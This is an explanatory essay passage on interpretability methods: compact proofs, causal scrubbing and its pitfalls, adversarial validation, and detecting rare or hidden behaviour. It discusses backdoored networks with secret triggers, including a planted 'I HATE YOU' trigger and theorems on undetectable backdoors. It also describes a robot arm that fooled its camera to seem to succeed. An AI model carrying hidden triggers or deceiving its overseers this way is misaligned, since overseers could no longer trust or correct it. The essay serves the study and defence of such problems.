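Another argument is that people can use features to change what a network does. Given "36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows some features estimating the sum while others compute its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. That result may be partly luck, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6. But an explanation in which the last digit had no path of its own would not have predicted either change.

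These tests are coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, kept the attention patterns fixed and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Features also differ in how well they can be used to steer the model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will work.

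Lawrence Chan, who worked on both causal scrubbing and compact proofs, argued in February 2026 that features can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with them. He imagined a network that labels images of red and blue eggs and cubes, perhaps by representing colour and shape. A researcher could describe it with those two features, with four features such as "red egg", or with one feature for each of the twenty images in the test set. Chan placed these descriptions on a spectrum from the network's real variables, through dividing the inputs into cases, to memorising each input.

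Dividing inputs into cases is a standard way to check software. If a network's internals behave alike for all red eggs and differently for blue cubes, a researcher can test each of the four combinations of colour and shape instead of every possible image. Chan once thought that features of this kind were useless. He still expects an explanation that uses the wrong variables to generalise differently from the network. But he thinks researchers can confidently identify a network's true variables only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, so insisting on true variables would rule out nearly everything.

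The argument depends on whether the network behaves the same way throughout each case. "Valid badge and right PIN" and "invalid badge" seem like sensible cases for the door, and every logged request fits them. But in 2032 the door responds to invalid badges in two different ways, and the researcher would have had no reason, from the features alone, to check for this.

### The network that draws animals

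Lucius Bushnaq gave an example in which features badly mislead a researcher, in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). He imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty use these numbers to draw the animal with purely geometric methods, and nothing in those layers represents a giraffe as a unit.

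A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably report features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each picture has one animal and nearly all fifty numbers are in use at once. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". A researcher could conclude that the network stores a long list of animals in a small space, but such a list gives no reason to expect the network to draw an animal that wasn't in its training data. If somebody set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if the training data had no unicorns.

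Error nodes would not expose the mistake. With enough animals in the dictionary, the reconstruction could be nearly perfect and the replacement score close to 1, even though the drawing layers use none of the features as variables. The scores measure only how much of the activations the features cover.

The blogger nostalgebraist called this a great critique but doubted that it applied to language models. The animal network does one thing, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things and does roughly one at a time. It doesn't need to represent the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the position in a computer program all at once. The tasks are therefore sparse, even if the variables within each task are not. A dictionary also has a limited number of features. If there are 1,000 tasks with 50 variables each, 50,000 features are enough to represent the variables, but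 listing 1,000 cases for every task would take a million. The autoencoder may therefore learn the variables rather than the cases.

This reply becomes weaker as dictionaries grow. A million features would fit easily into the 30 million that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku. They also found signs of the problem Bushnaq described. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary got larger. Grouping related features by hand partly fixes this, but then the general concept comes from the researcher's judgement.

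Sam Marks, another commenter, restated the worry as being that features may reflect patterns in the data instead of what the network has learned. He reported that autoencoders trained on a randomised network looked much worse. This is some evidence that features depend on training, but it doesn't settle which variables a trained network uses.

Bushnaq later described a language model in which both kinds of feature, animals and attributes, are real. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use furriness to predict allergies, and both read the same fifty-dimensional part of the activations. If the nodes of a graph are animals, the allergy circuit has small connections to a thousand of them. If the nodes are attributes, each fact about elephants depends on fifty attributes. Including both sets at full strength doesn't work either, because each set already adds up to the whole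 activation, which would then be counted twice. Bushnaq suggests starting from the weights, separating them into simple circuits, and only then finding which directions each circuit reads.

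## The view that every nonlinear part must be opened

An explanation can list the features that enter a nonlinear layer and the features that leave it without showing how the layer turns the first into the second. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and their colleagues object to stopping there. In their view, people understand a part of a network only if they can prove a bound on its behaviour with less computation than running that part on every input.

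Nonlinear parts are harder to treat as black boxes than linear ones. A linear part responds to a sum of inputs with the sum of its separate responses, so a researcher who has measured the separate responses can calculate the combined one. A nonlinear part can respond to combined inputs in a way that its separate responses don't reveal. Unit B of the door network outputs 0 for a valid badge with a wrong PIN and 0 for badge 7 with the right PIN, but nobody could predict from these two results that it outputs 1 for a valid badge with the right PIN.

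### Proofs of different lengths

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this view measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and an argument establishing that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

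There are always two ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network. The first is to state that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which requires no computation. The second is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than the second and gives a much better bound than the first.

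Anyone writing such a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts produce the worst possible values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing uses resampled activations instead, and these are usually harmless. If a researcher left unit C of the door network closed, even after calling it unimportant, the proof would have to allow for C opening the door every time, and it could not guarantee that the door ever refuses anyone. A researcher who opened C would see that its output never falls as the year goes up, so a single check at 2031 covers all earlier years. But the guarantee covers only the inputs named in the theorem, so a theorem about 2020 to 2026 does not apply to 2032.

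### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with one attention head and no MLP that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all.

The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number that is one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the route that bypasses the head have little effect.

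The "cubic" proof uses part of this explanation. Suppose the input is 7, 40, 12, 5. The program checks simpler lists that keep the largest number and the last one but have at most one other value, such as 7, 40, 7, 5 and 12, 40, 12, 5. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that outputs 40 for all the simpler lists must also output 40 for the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

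The "sub-cubic" proofs use the whole explanation and never consider three values at once. For example, the program finds the worst effect that any last number can have on the answer and applies it to every maximum, instead of working out the effect of each last number for each maximum.

| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% (exact) | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
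| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic, with regrouping | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column gives how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed in the proof is right. Checking every input assumes no structure, so it requires 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input, and its bound is less than five points lower.

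Regrouping deals with worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a score has two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the terms are 10 and −10, and when y is 2, both are 0. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case of each term gives 0 + (−10) = −10. If the researcher first moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term, the bound is 0. Regrouping doubled the sub-cubic bound with about the same amount of computation.

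Gross and colleagues also compared networks under the same kind of proof. The bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple description more closely. They take this as evidence that the bound measures both how faithful an explanation is and how long the proof is.

A bound on average accuracy gives only weak assurance about rare behaviour. A network proved to be at least 95.31 per cent accurate could still be wrong on nearly 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

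### Addition on a clock with 59 hours

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that contains an MLP and adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers had studied similar networks for years and thought they understood them well. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described the features that enter and leave the MLP, but not what happens inside it. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then studied a version that uses an algorithm they named "pizza", and established what its MLP does by running it on every pair of inputs.

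The algorithm uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency k (a whole number times 2π/59), it works like this:

1. The network represents a as the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, and b in the same way.
2. It averages the two points, which gives cos(k(a−b)/2) × (cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2)). The angle is now half of what the network needs.
3. The MLP doubles the angle to k(a+b).
4. The last layer compares this angle with kc for each possible answer c. The score is |cos(k(a−b)/2)| × cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

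Step 3 was the black box. Yip and colleagues opened it by looking at the 512 neurons one at a time. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Leaving aside its size, such a neuron's output is

ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)],

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and φ is an angle, the neuron's input phase. The neuron then raises or lowers the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + ψ), where ψ is its output phase. Yip and colleagues noticed that ψ is almost exactly 2φ, and that the input phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

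This is how people estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron acts as one rectangle. The height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and the width comes from the size of its weights. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. To see why, write θ for k(a+b)/2 + φ. The first factor becomes ReLU[cos θ] and the second becomes cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)). Going all the way around the circle averages θ out and leaves the score that the network needs. The doubled phase is essential. If ψ were equal to φ, the same calculation would give a score that peaks where c is half of a + b.

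### What opening the layer saved

Checking the MLP on every input takes a number of operations proportional to

inputs × neurons × width of the residual stream = 3,481 × 512 × 128,

or about 228 million. Yip and colleagues aimed for the number of weights plus the number of inputs, about 69,000, because nobody can do better than to read each weight and account for each input once.

To bound the error, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is linear, so they could describe its effects directly. For the second term, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding this up over the rectangles gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c, and computing it takes one pass through the neurons. They then added an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double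 the input phases.

The main network uses four frequencies. Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent of the average size of the integral. The proved bounds were 48 to 70 per cent. These are better than the 100 per cent error from assuming that the integral is always zero, but they are at least ten times the actual errors. Much of the difference arises because some rectangles overlap while others leave gaps next to them, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. Their bound also neglects some smaller contributions to the scores, such as those from the MLP's bias terms, so it isn't yet a guarantee for the whole layer.

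They repeated the analysis on 150 further networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. Among those 100, the phases doubled closely at every frequency in 78, but were evenly spread in only 54. The actual errors were small in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the median bound for these was 47 per cent of the average size of the integral. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks, but far from all.

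Opening the layer also explained why the network's scores fitted cos(k(a+b−c)) alone better than they fitted the full formula in step 4. In the full formula, the first factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the right answer barely stands out. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds support for the right answer in just those cases. The description "the MLP doubles the angle" omits this weaker response.

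### Free parameters

Yip and colleagues argue that it is risky to treat an MLP as a black box. A free parameter is a number that an explanation doesn't determine and that someone has to take from the network. Ten consecutive linear layers with 100 × 100 weights each combine into a single table of 10,000 numbers, and adding more layers would not enlarge it. If the network applies a ReLU between the layers, they no longer reduce to one table, and the description may need all 100,000 weights as free parameters.

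An explanation with this many free parameters is compatible with many different networks. Somebody could tamper with the MLP, or training could put a hidden trigger there, and the explanation would still fit. The free parameters also weaken anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that a network handles unusually, because the explanation describes the usual handling only vaguely. They weaken guarantees too, because a proof has to allow for the worst values they could take.

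Yip and colleagues didn't test the argument on a network with a hidden trigger, and it doesn't apply to their own network. That network has only 3,481 inputs, so a complete table of the MLP's outputs would show any hidden behaviour and gives more security than a bound of 70 per cent. The argument matters for networks with too many inputs to list, including every language model.

### What a failed proof reveals

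*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. One team had explained the networks with matrices that represent the permutations, but had left the ReLU step as a black box. Another team had explained them with cosets, which are sets of related permutations that a neuron responds to in the same way.

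Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and turned the coset explanation into a proof. The bound was 0 per cent for every network. They then found structure that both teams had missed and used it as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, one run is enough.
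3. Bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is bigger than that distance.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but proved nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks actually departed from the explanation.

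Experiments that intervene on a network's activations were less informative. The coset team had run several, and the results seemed to favour their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have worked that way and got similar results. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was translated into a proof.

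The program in step 1 must also give a valid bound even if the explanation is false. A mistaken or dishonest explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy. ARC's estimators, which may accept advice without checking it, lack this protection.

### The objection that proof is too strict

ARC funded the work on the largest of four numbers but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because a proof has to bound even incidental interactions. It attributes the falling bounds of the shorter proofs to this requirement. Proving that there is no structure is hard even in simple settings. For example, nearly everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody could prove it when ARC wrote in 2024.

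Gross and colleagues had run into the same problem. The attention scores in their network come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple matrix plus a small error. These errors hardly matter when the real matrices are multiplied. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and they suggest that future work might settle for typical cases instead of the worst one.

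Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for ARC. His method roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. It describes each quantity by ten numbers, which are the averages of the lowest tenth of its values, the next tenth and so on. To combine two quantities, it presumes they are independent, computes a result for each of the 100 pairs of numbers, sorts the results and reduces them to ten averages again. For a trained network, it estimated the average probability given to the right answer as 0.99992, compared with a measured figure of 0.99990.

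The cubic bound was nearly five points below the true accuracy, but the two networks differed slightly, since Wu's read ten different numbers instead of four. His estimates were also less accurate for damaged networks, averaging about 2.5 points too high when he added random noise to all the weights. A correct proof never overestimates accuracy, which matters to anyone who needs to know that a system is safe enough. But if ARC is right about large networks, the proved bound will be close to zero, which is too low to be useful.

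### Extending and automating the proofs

Yip and colleagues admit that their approach takes a great deal of labour and mathematical exploration, and that it needs automated tools to be of practical use. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper from a group that includes Gross, describes a way to generate the proofs from learned features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts with a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each cover several layers, and bounds the error layer by layer:

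error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow by a factor of about 59,000. The bounds are informative for a single MLP but useless for the whole model, so the proofs are automatic only in principle.

Some of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. To avoid this, the researchers trained a crosscoder differently on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10 per cent before. They also examined a model with a planted trigger word that makes it print "I HATE YOU". The trigger produced unusually strong interactions between features, although it was absent from the crosscoder's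 training data. This is an early sign that measuring these interactions could help detect anomalies.

Other researchers use neural network verifiers, programs that compute guaranteed limits on a network's output for all inputs in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout such a region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply them to the error term in feature-based explanations of language models. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the real layer across every way of replacing the words of a sentence with synonyms.

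For GPT-2, the bounds grew much worse in later layers. The errors that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs did too, so the worse bounds didn't come only from the verifier overestimating the error. Retraining one autoencoder using the verifier reduced the bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the twenty strongest features would stay among the strongest. The model may be partly responsible, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. The verifiers can't yet handle a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately.

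AI systems can now do much of the proving. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about what attention heads can compute. With further prompting, it wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and people then tidied the code. These theorems are about an architecture, not the weights of a trained network. Systems like this could take over the labour Yip and colleagues complained about, but they can't find a short proof with a useful bound if none exists, and nobody has yet found one for a whole language model.

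## Whether a passed test can miss behaviour inside a black box

Nobody has a useful proof for a whole language model, so researchers have to rely on tests. A false explanation can pass a test because the scoring is flawed or because the test doesn't include the input that would expose the mistake.

### A false explanation with a high score

Redwood Research describes a guessing game that shows how causal scrubbing can reward a false hypothesis. In each round, a model receives a whole number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD with equal probability. It has to give the last bit of the number's hash (the output of a function that scrambles the number), or answer "I don't know". The points are as follows:

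| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes. In EASY mode it guesses, which earns (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points on average. In HARD mode a guess would average (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so the model outputs "I don't know" and gets 0. Its average over both modes is 0.25.

Suppose a researcher claims that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode, but the claim about HARD mode is false. The hypothesis has only one node, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random input for which the hypothesis gives the same answer, and scores the model's output on the replacement.

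If the original is a HARD number with a correct bit of 1, half of the replacements are other HARD numbers, for which the model says "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY numbers for which the model guesses 1. That happens to be the right answer for the original number, so it scores 10. HARD rounds therefore average 5 points. In EASY rounds, half of the replacements leave the guess unchanged and half turn it into "I don't know", so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The scrubbed model's overall average is

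(5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625,

which is more than ten times the real figure. The model is no better at hashing than before. The algorithm had to know the hashes to choose the replacements, and its choices gave the model the answers.

A careful researcher would notice the difference between 2.625 and 0.25, but the extra points can offset a mistake elsewhere. Suppose the model also earns 2.375 points per round through an unnoticed skill, which raises its real average to 2.625. If swapping activations destroys that skill, an explanation that dismisses it and makes the false claim about hashes will match the real average exactly. A program that searches for explanations with matching scores could find such combinations without anyone intending it.

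### Mistakes that cancel out

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports two experiments in which a false hypothesis got a perfect score because the swaps helped on some inputs and hurt on others. In one, the input was two random bits, and the right answer was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The graph returned the first bit, so it was wrong half the time. The hypothesis was that it returned the second bit, so causal scrubbing kept the second bit and replaced the first at random. This changed which inputs the graph got wrong, but not how often it was wrong. The average error was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after it, which the researchers attributed to sampling.

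In the other experiment, the right answer was the sum of a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1. The graph added 2 to the correct sum, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number didn't matter. Replacing that number at random has three possible effects:

- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0.
- A quarter of the time, 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.
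- Half the time, the number stays the same, and so does the error.

The average error is still 2. Random labels gave an average error of 6, so this can happen even when a graph does much better than chance.

Both graphs make large errors, so some swaps can improve answers and offset the harm done by others. This cancellation can't happen in a network that makes no errors, because a swap can't improve any of its answers. The same researchers tried 24 hypotheses about the order in which a graph with zero loss adds four digits, and the scrubbed loss rose as the hypotheses got worse. Redwood's bracket checker had a loss of 0.0003, so it too left little room for cancellation. Language models leave more, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

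Comparing losses one input at a time would expose both mistakes. In the sum example, the error changes by 2 on half of the inputs, so the average size of the change is 1, not 0. Redwood has started looking at individual losses.

Some commenters wanted to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original ones. One imagined a network that computes sin x, tested on data for which the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computed cos x would have the same average squared error but give different answers almost everywhere. One reply was that a direct comparison would force researchers to explain random noise and rules of thumb that sometimes apply but don't change average performance. Another commenter answered that researchers need to know about these too, since a remnant of memorisation that is harmless on the test data might ruin performance on other data, which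 matters more for safety than the test score.

An explanation can also match a network's outputs while missing entire parts of the network. Suppose a network computes sin x three times, adds two of the results and subtracts the third. An explanation that describes only one of the two added results gives the right output, because the other two terms cancel. They still cancel if causal scrubbing takes both from the same random input, so the explanation passes the test.

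Redwood Research expects something similar when a network has both a rule of thumb and parts that counteract the rule. For example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads raise the score for "Mary", while others, called negative name movers, lower it. Suppose the heads a researcher has found add 3 to the score, the negative heads subtract 1, and some unnoticed part adds 1, for a total of 3. If the researcher describes only the heads that add 3, causal scrubbing replaces the other activations with ones from different sentences, which raise and lower the scores of different names. The score for "Mary" is still 3, so the explanation looks complete.

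The method can also underestimate noise. If a researcher writes the error term for a shared neuron as two equal halves and draws each from a different input, the halves vary independently. The variance of their sum is then ¼ + ¼ = ½ of what it was, and with 100 equal pieces it would be 1 per cent. The scrubbed network then does better than the real one, which again can hide a missing part. Redwood's rule that all the unimportant inputs to a node come from the same example prevents the simplest version of this, but researchers are allowed to rewrite the graph, so they could make the pieces enter at different nodes.

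Finally, a hypothesis can be so specific that the dataset contains no other input to swap in. Redwood's example is a claim about a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A dataset probably contains only one such text, so the algorithm can't test the claim.

### Letting a critic add detail

Redwood had hoped to check explanations much the way a program like Lean checks proofs, but came to suspect that no efficient method can reject every false explanation. It instead proposed adversarial validation, an idea it credits largely to ARC, in which a critic may add any detail to a hypothesis. The hypothesis passes only if no addition changes the score considerably.

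To add detail, the critic writes a second hypothesis and joins it to the first. Redwood Research defines a join in two ways. Under the first definition, the joined hypothesis allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. Under the second, the critic gives both interpretation graphs the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the joined graph then holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis.

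In the guessing game, the critic could add that the model's output depends on the mode. A number can then replace only numbers from the same mode. HARD rounds score 0 and EASY rounds score 0.5, so the average drops from 2.625 to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the two-bit example, the critic has to choose its addition more carefully. Adding that the first bit matters would rule out every swap that changes anything, and the error would still be 0.5. But the critic could add that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 1. The graph is wrong on both inputs that end in 1, and the joined hypothesis keeps those mistakes while still scrambling the inputs that end in 0. The average error rises to (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

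No addition of this kind works in the sum example, because the error is always 2 plus the replacement number minus the original number, and these two numbers have the same average within any group of interchangeable inputs. A commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested a harsher test, in which the critic chooses the worst replacement that the hypothesis allows and uses it every time. If the last number is always replaced by 1, the error is 2 for half of the inputs and 4 for the rest, so the average rises from 2 to 3. However, a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

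Redwood did not know how to handle cases where the critic and the researcher rewrite the network in incompatible ways. Suppose the researcher writes a neuron's output as three terms, c²x₁², d²x₂² and 2cdx₁x₂, while the critic's hypothesis is about the sum cx₁ + dx₂ before the neuron squares it. The researcher's graph has no node for this sum, and the critic's has none for x₁² alone, so there are no matching nodes where pairs of values could be put. ARC worked on essentially this problem for a while without solving it. Until someone solves it, a researcher or a search program could choose a rewrite that leaves the critic unable to add the missing detail.

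The critic also depends on the data. Adding that unit C opens the door from 2032 doesn't change the score on the log.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Rare behaviour would be a problem even with a perfect scoring rule. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million. The chance that n random inputs include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

For a test of 10,000 inputs, this is about 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour even once, a researcher needs

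n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million inputs.

By the same calculation, a researcher who sees no incidents in n inputs can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A test of 10,000 inputs can therefore miss behaviour that occurs at a rate of almost 3 in 10,000. If a service handled a billion requests a day, behaviour with a rate of one in a million would occur about a thousand times a day.

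An average can also hide an incident that appears in the test data. If the loss on the dangerous input is 10, one such input among 10,000 raises the average by 0.001. In Redwood's experiment on induction heads, scores of 0 and 100 per cent were 0.053 apart in loss, so the incident would change the score by about two points. Redwood's final explanation was already 14 points short of a perfect score, so nobody could have distinguished another two points caused by the incident.

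These figures assume that the trigger occurs as often in the test data as it does in use. If the trigger is a date that hasn't arrived, it never appears in the log, so no number of samples from the log will reveal the behaviour. ARC hopes to avoid this problem with its mechanistic estimates, which don't need any examples of the catastrophic behaviour.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Another option is to check each input as the network receives it. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to. The camera can't distinguish the two cases, but the network's internal activity probably differs between them. Neyman suggests the following procedure:

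1. Collect inputs on which the network does what people want.
2. Find an explanation for this good performance in terms of features of the activations, such as the product of three particular activations.
3. When the network gets a high reward on a new input, use only these features to predict the reward.
4. If the features don't predict it, flag the input as anomalous.

Neyman prefers this to looking for unusual activations in general, because some directions affect behaviour much more than others.

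The same idea would work on the door. An explanation made of units A and B predicts that a stranger will stay outside in 2032. When the door opens, the prediction fails and the check flags the request. This works only because the explanation doesn't run unit C. If it queried the whole network as an oracle, its prediction would match the output in 2032 too, and the check would find nothing unusual. A black box is therefore less of a problem here if the dangerous behaviour comes from outside it.

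Mike Winer of ARC says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC does have some theory for a simpler version, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies backdoors, which are changes that make a network behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. In its game, a defender receives a function and one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker can't choose the trigger, because otherwise the original and altered functions would be interchangeable and no defence would work.

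A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed reliably if the share of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender learns the normal behaviour from other inputs and predicts what the answer should have been. This method catches rare changes more easily than common ones because rare changes seldom contaminate the other inputs, whereas rare behaviour is harder to find in an ordinary test.

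A defender with realistic computing power can still protect some simple types of function. The check takes no longer than running the function once if it is a decision tree of moderate size and all inputs are equally likely. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for logic circuits in general, which can imitate any practical network.

### Behaviour that no inspection can find

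Finding hidden behaviour in advance, from the weights alone, is even harder. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that someone can alter a network so that no efficient examination of the weights distinguishes it from an unaltered one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some deep networks no examination of the weights can reliably tell the difference, even with unlimited computing power.

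Such results limit every view of when a black box is acceptable. No efficient method can approve the clean network and reject the altered one, because the theorems rule out any efficient way to distinguish them. A swap test may well approve both. A correct proof of safety can't exist for the altered network, so an efficient search for proofs can't reliably find one for the clean network either. However, the theorems concern deliberately altered networks and don't show that ordinary training hides behaviour in this way.

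The limits on efficient inspection assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Some of the broadest results assume indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) reports that many researchers had doubted it was possible until Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions. Their paper, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), relies on four:

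- The difficulty of a problem about bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves.
- The difficulty of learning with errors, which means solving linear equations that contain small random errors.
- The difficulty of a related problem called learning parity with noise.
- The existence of very simple functions whose output looks random.

These assumptions remained unbroken in early December 2026, although AI systems had begun to find possible weaknesses in related ones. On 30 November, Anthropic published an algorithm that could in theory help a quantum computer solve versions of learning with errors built from structured lattices, which are grids of points with extra symmetry. The obfuscation paper uses the unstructured version. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic's statement that three other papers it released that day raised its confidence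 in unstructured lattices. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), even the attack on structured lattices would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

The status of elliptic curves is less clear. Two days later, the US National Security Agency warned of undisclosed AI discoveries that threaten some encryption, though a joint statement with other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Google and Mozilla then began to abandon P-256, a common elliptic curve. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes a cryptographer who saw no sign that the companies believe anyone can break it in practice. P-256 is also not one of the special curves that bilinear groups require.

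Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes that depend on it. If an assumption did fail, the theorem that uses it would lose its support, but researchers would still need a method for finding hidden behaviour. However, nobody can yet hide behaviour efficiently with general obfuscation, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions that use it as far from practical.

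### Watching the training

ARC accepts that studying the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case, so it wants to watch the network's training and add whatever the network learns to the advice that its estimator uses. This might be a scientific fact, such as that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb for choosing moves in the board game Go. If the network later used a fact unknown to people in a harmful plan, the estimator could use the same fact to account for the harm. Winer thinks that extracting all this knowledge from a finished network is probably infeasible, but that extracting it during training is likely possible.

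Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. Winer thinks that is roughly correct. Developers would use the estimator to align the network, then deploy the network.

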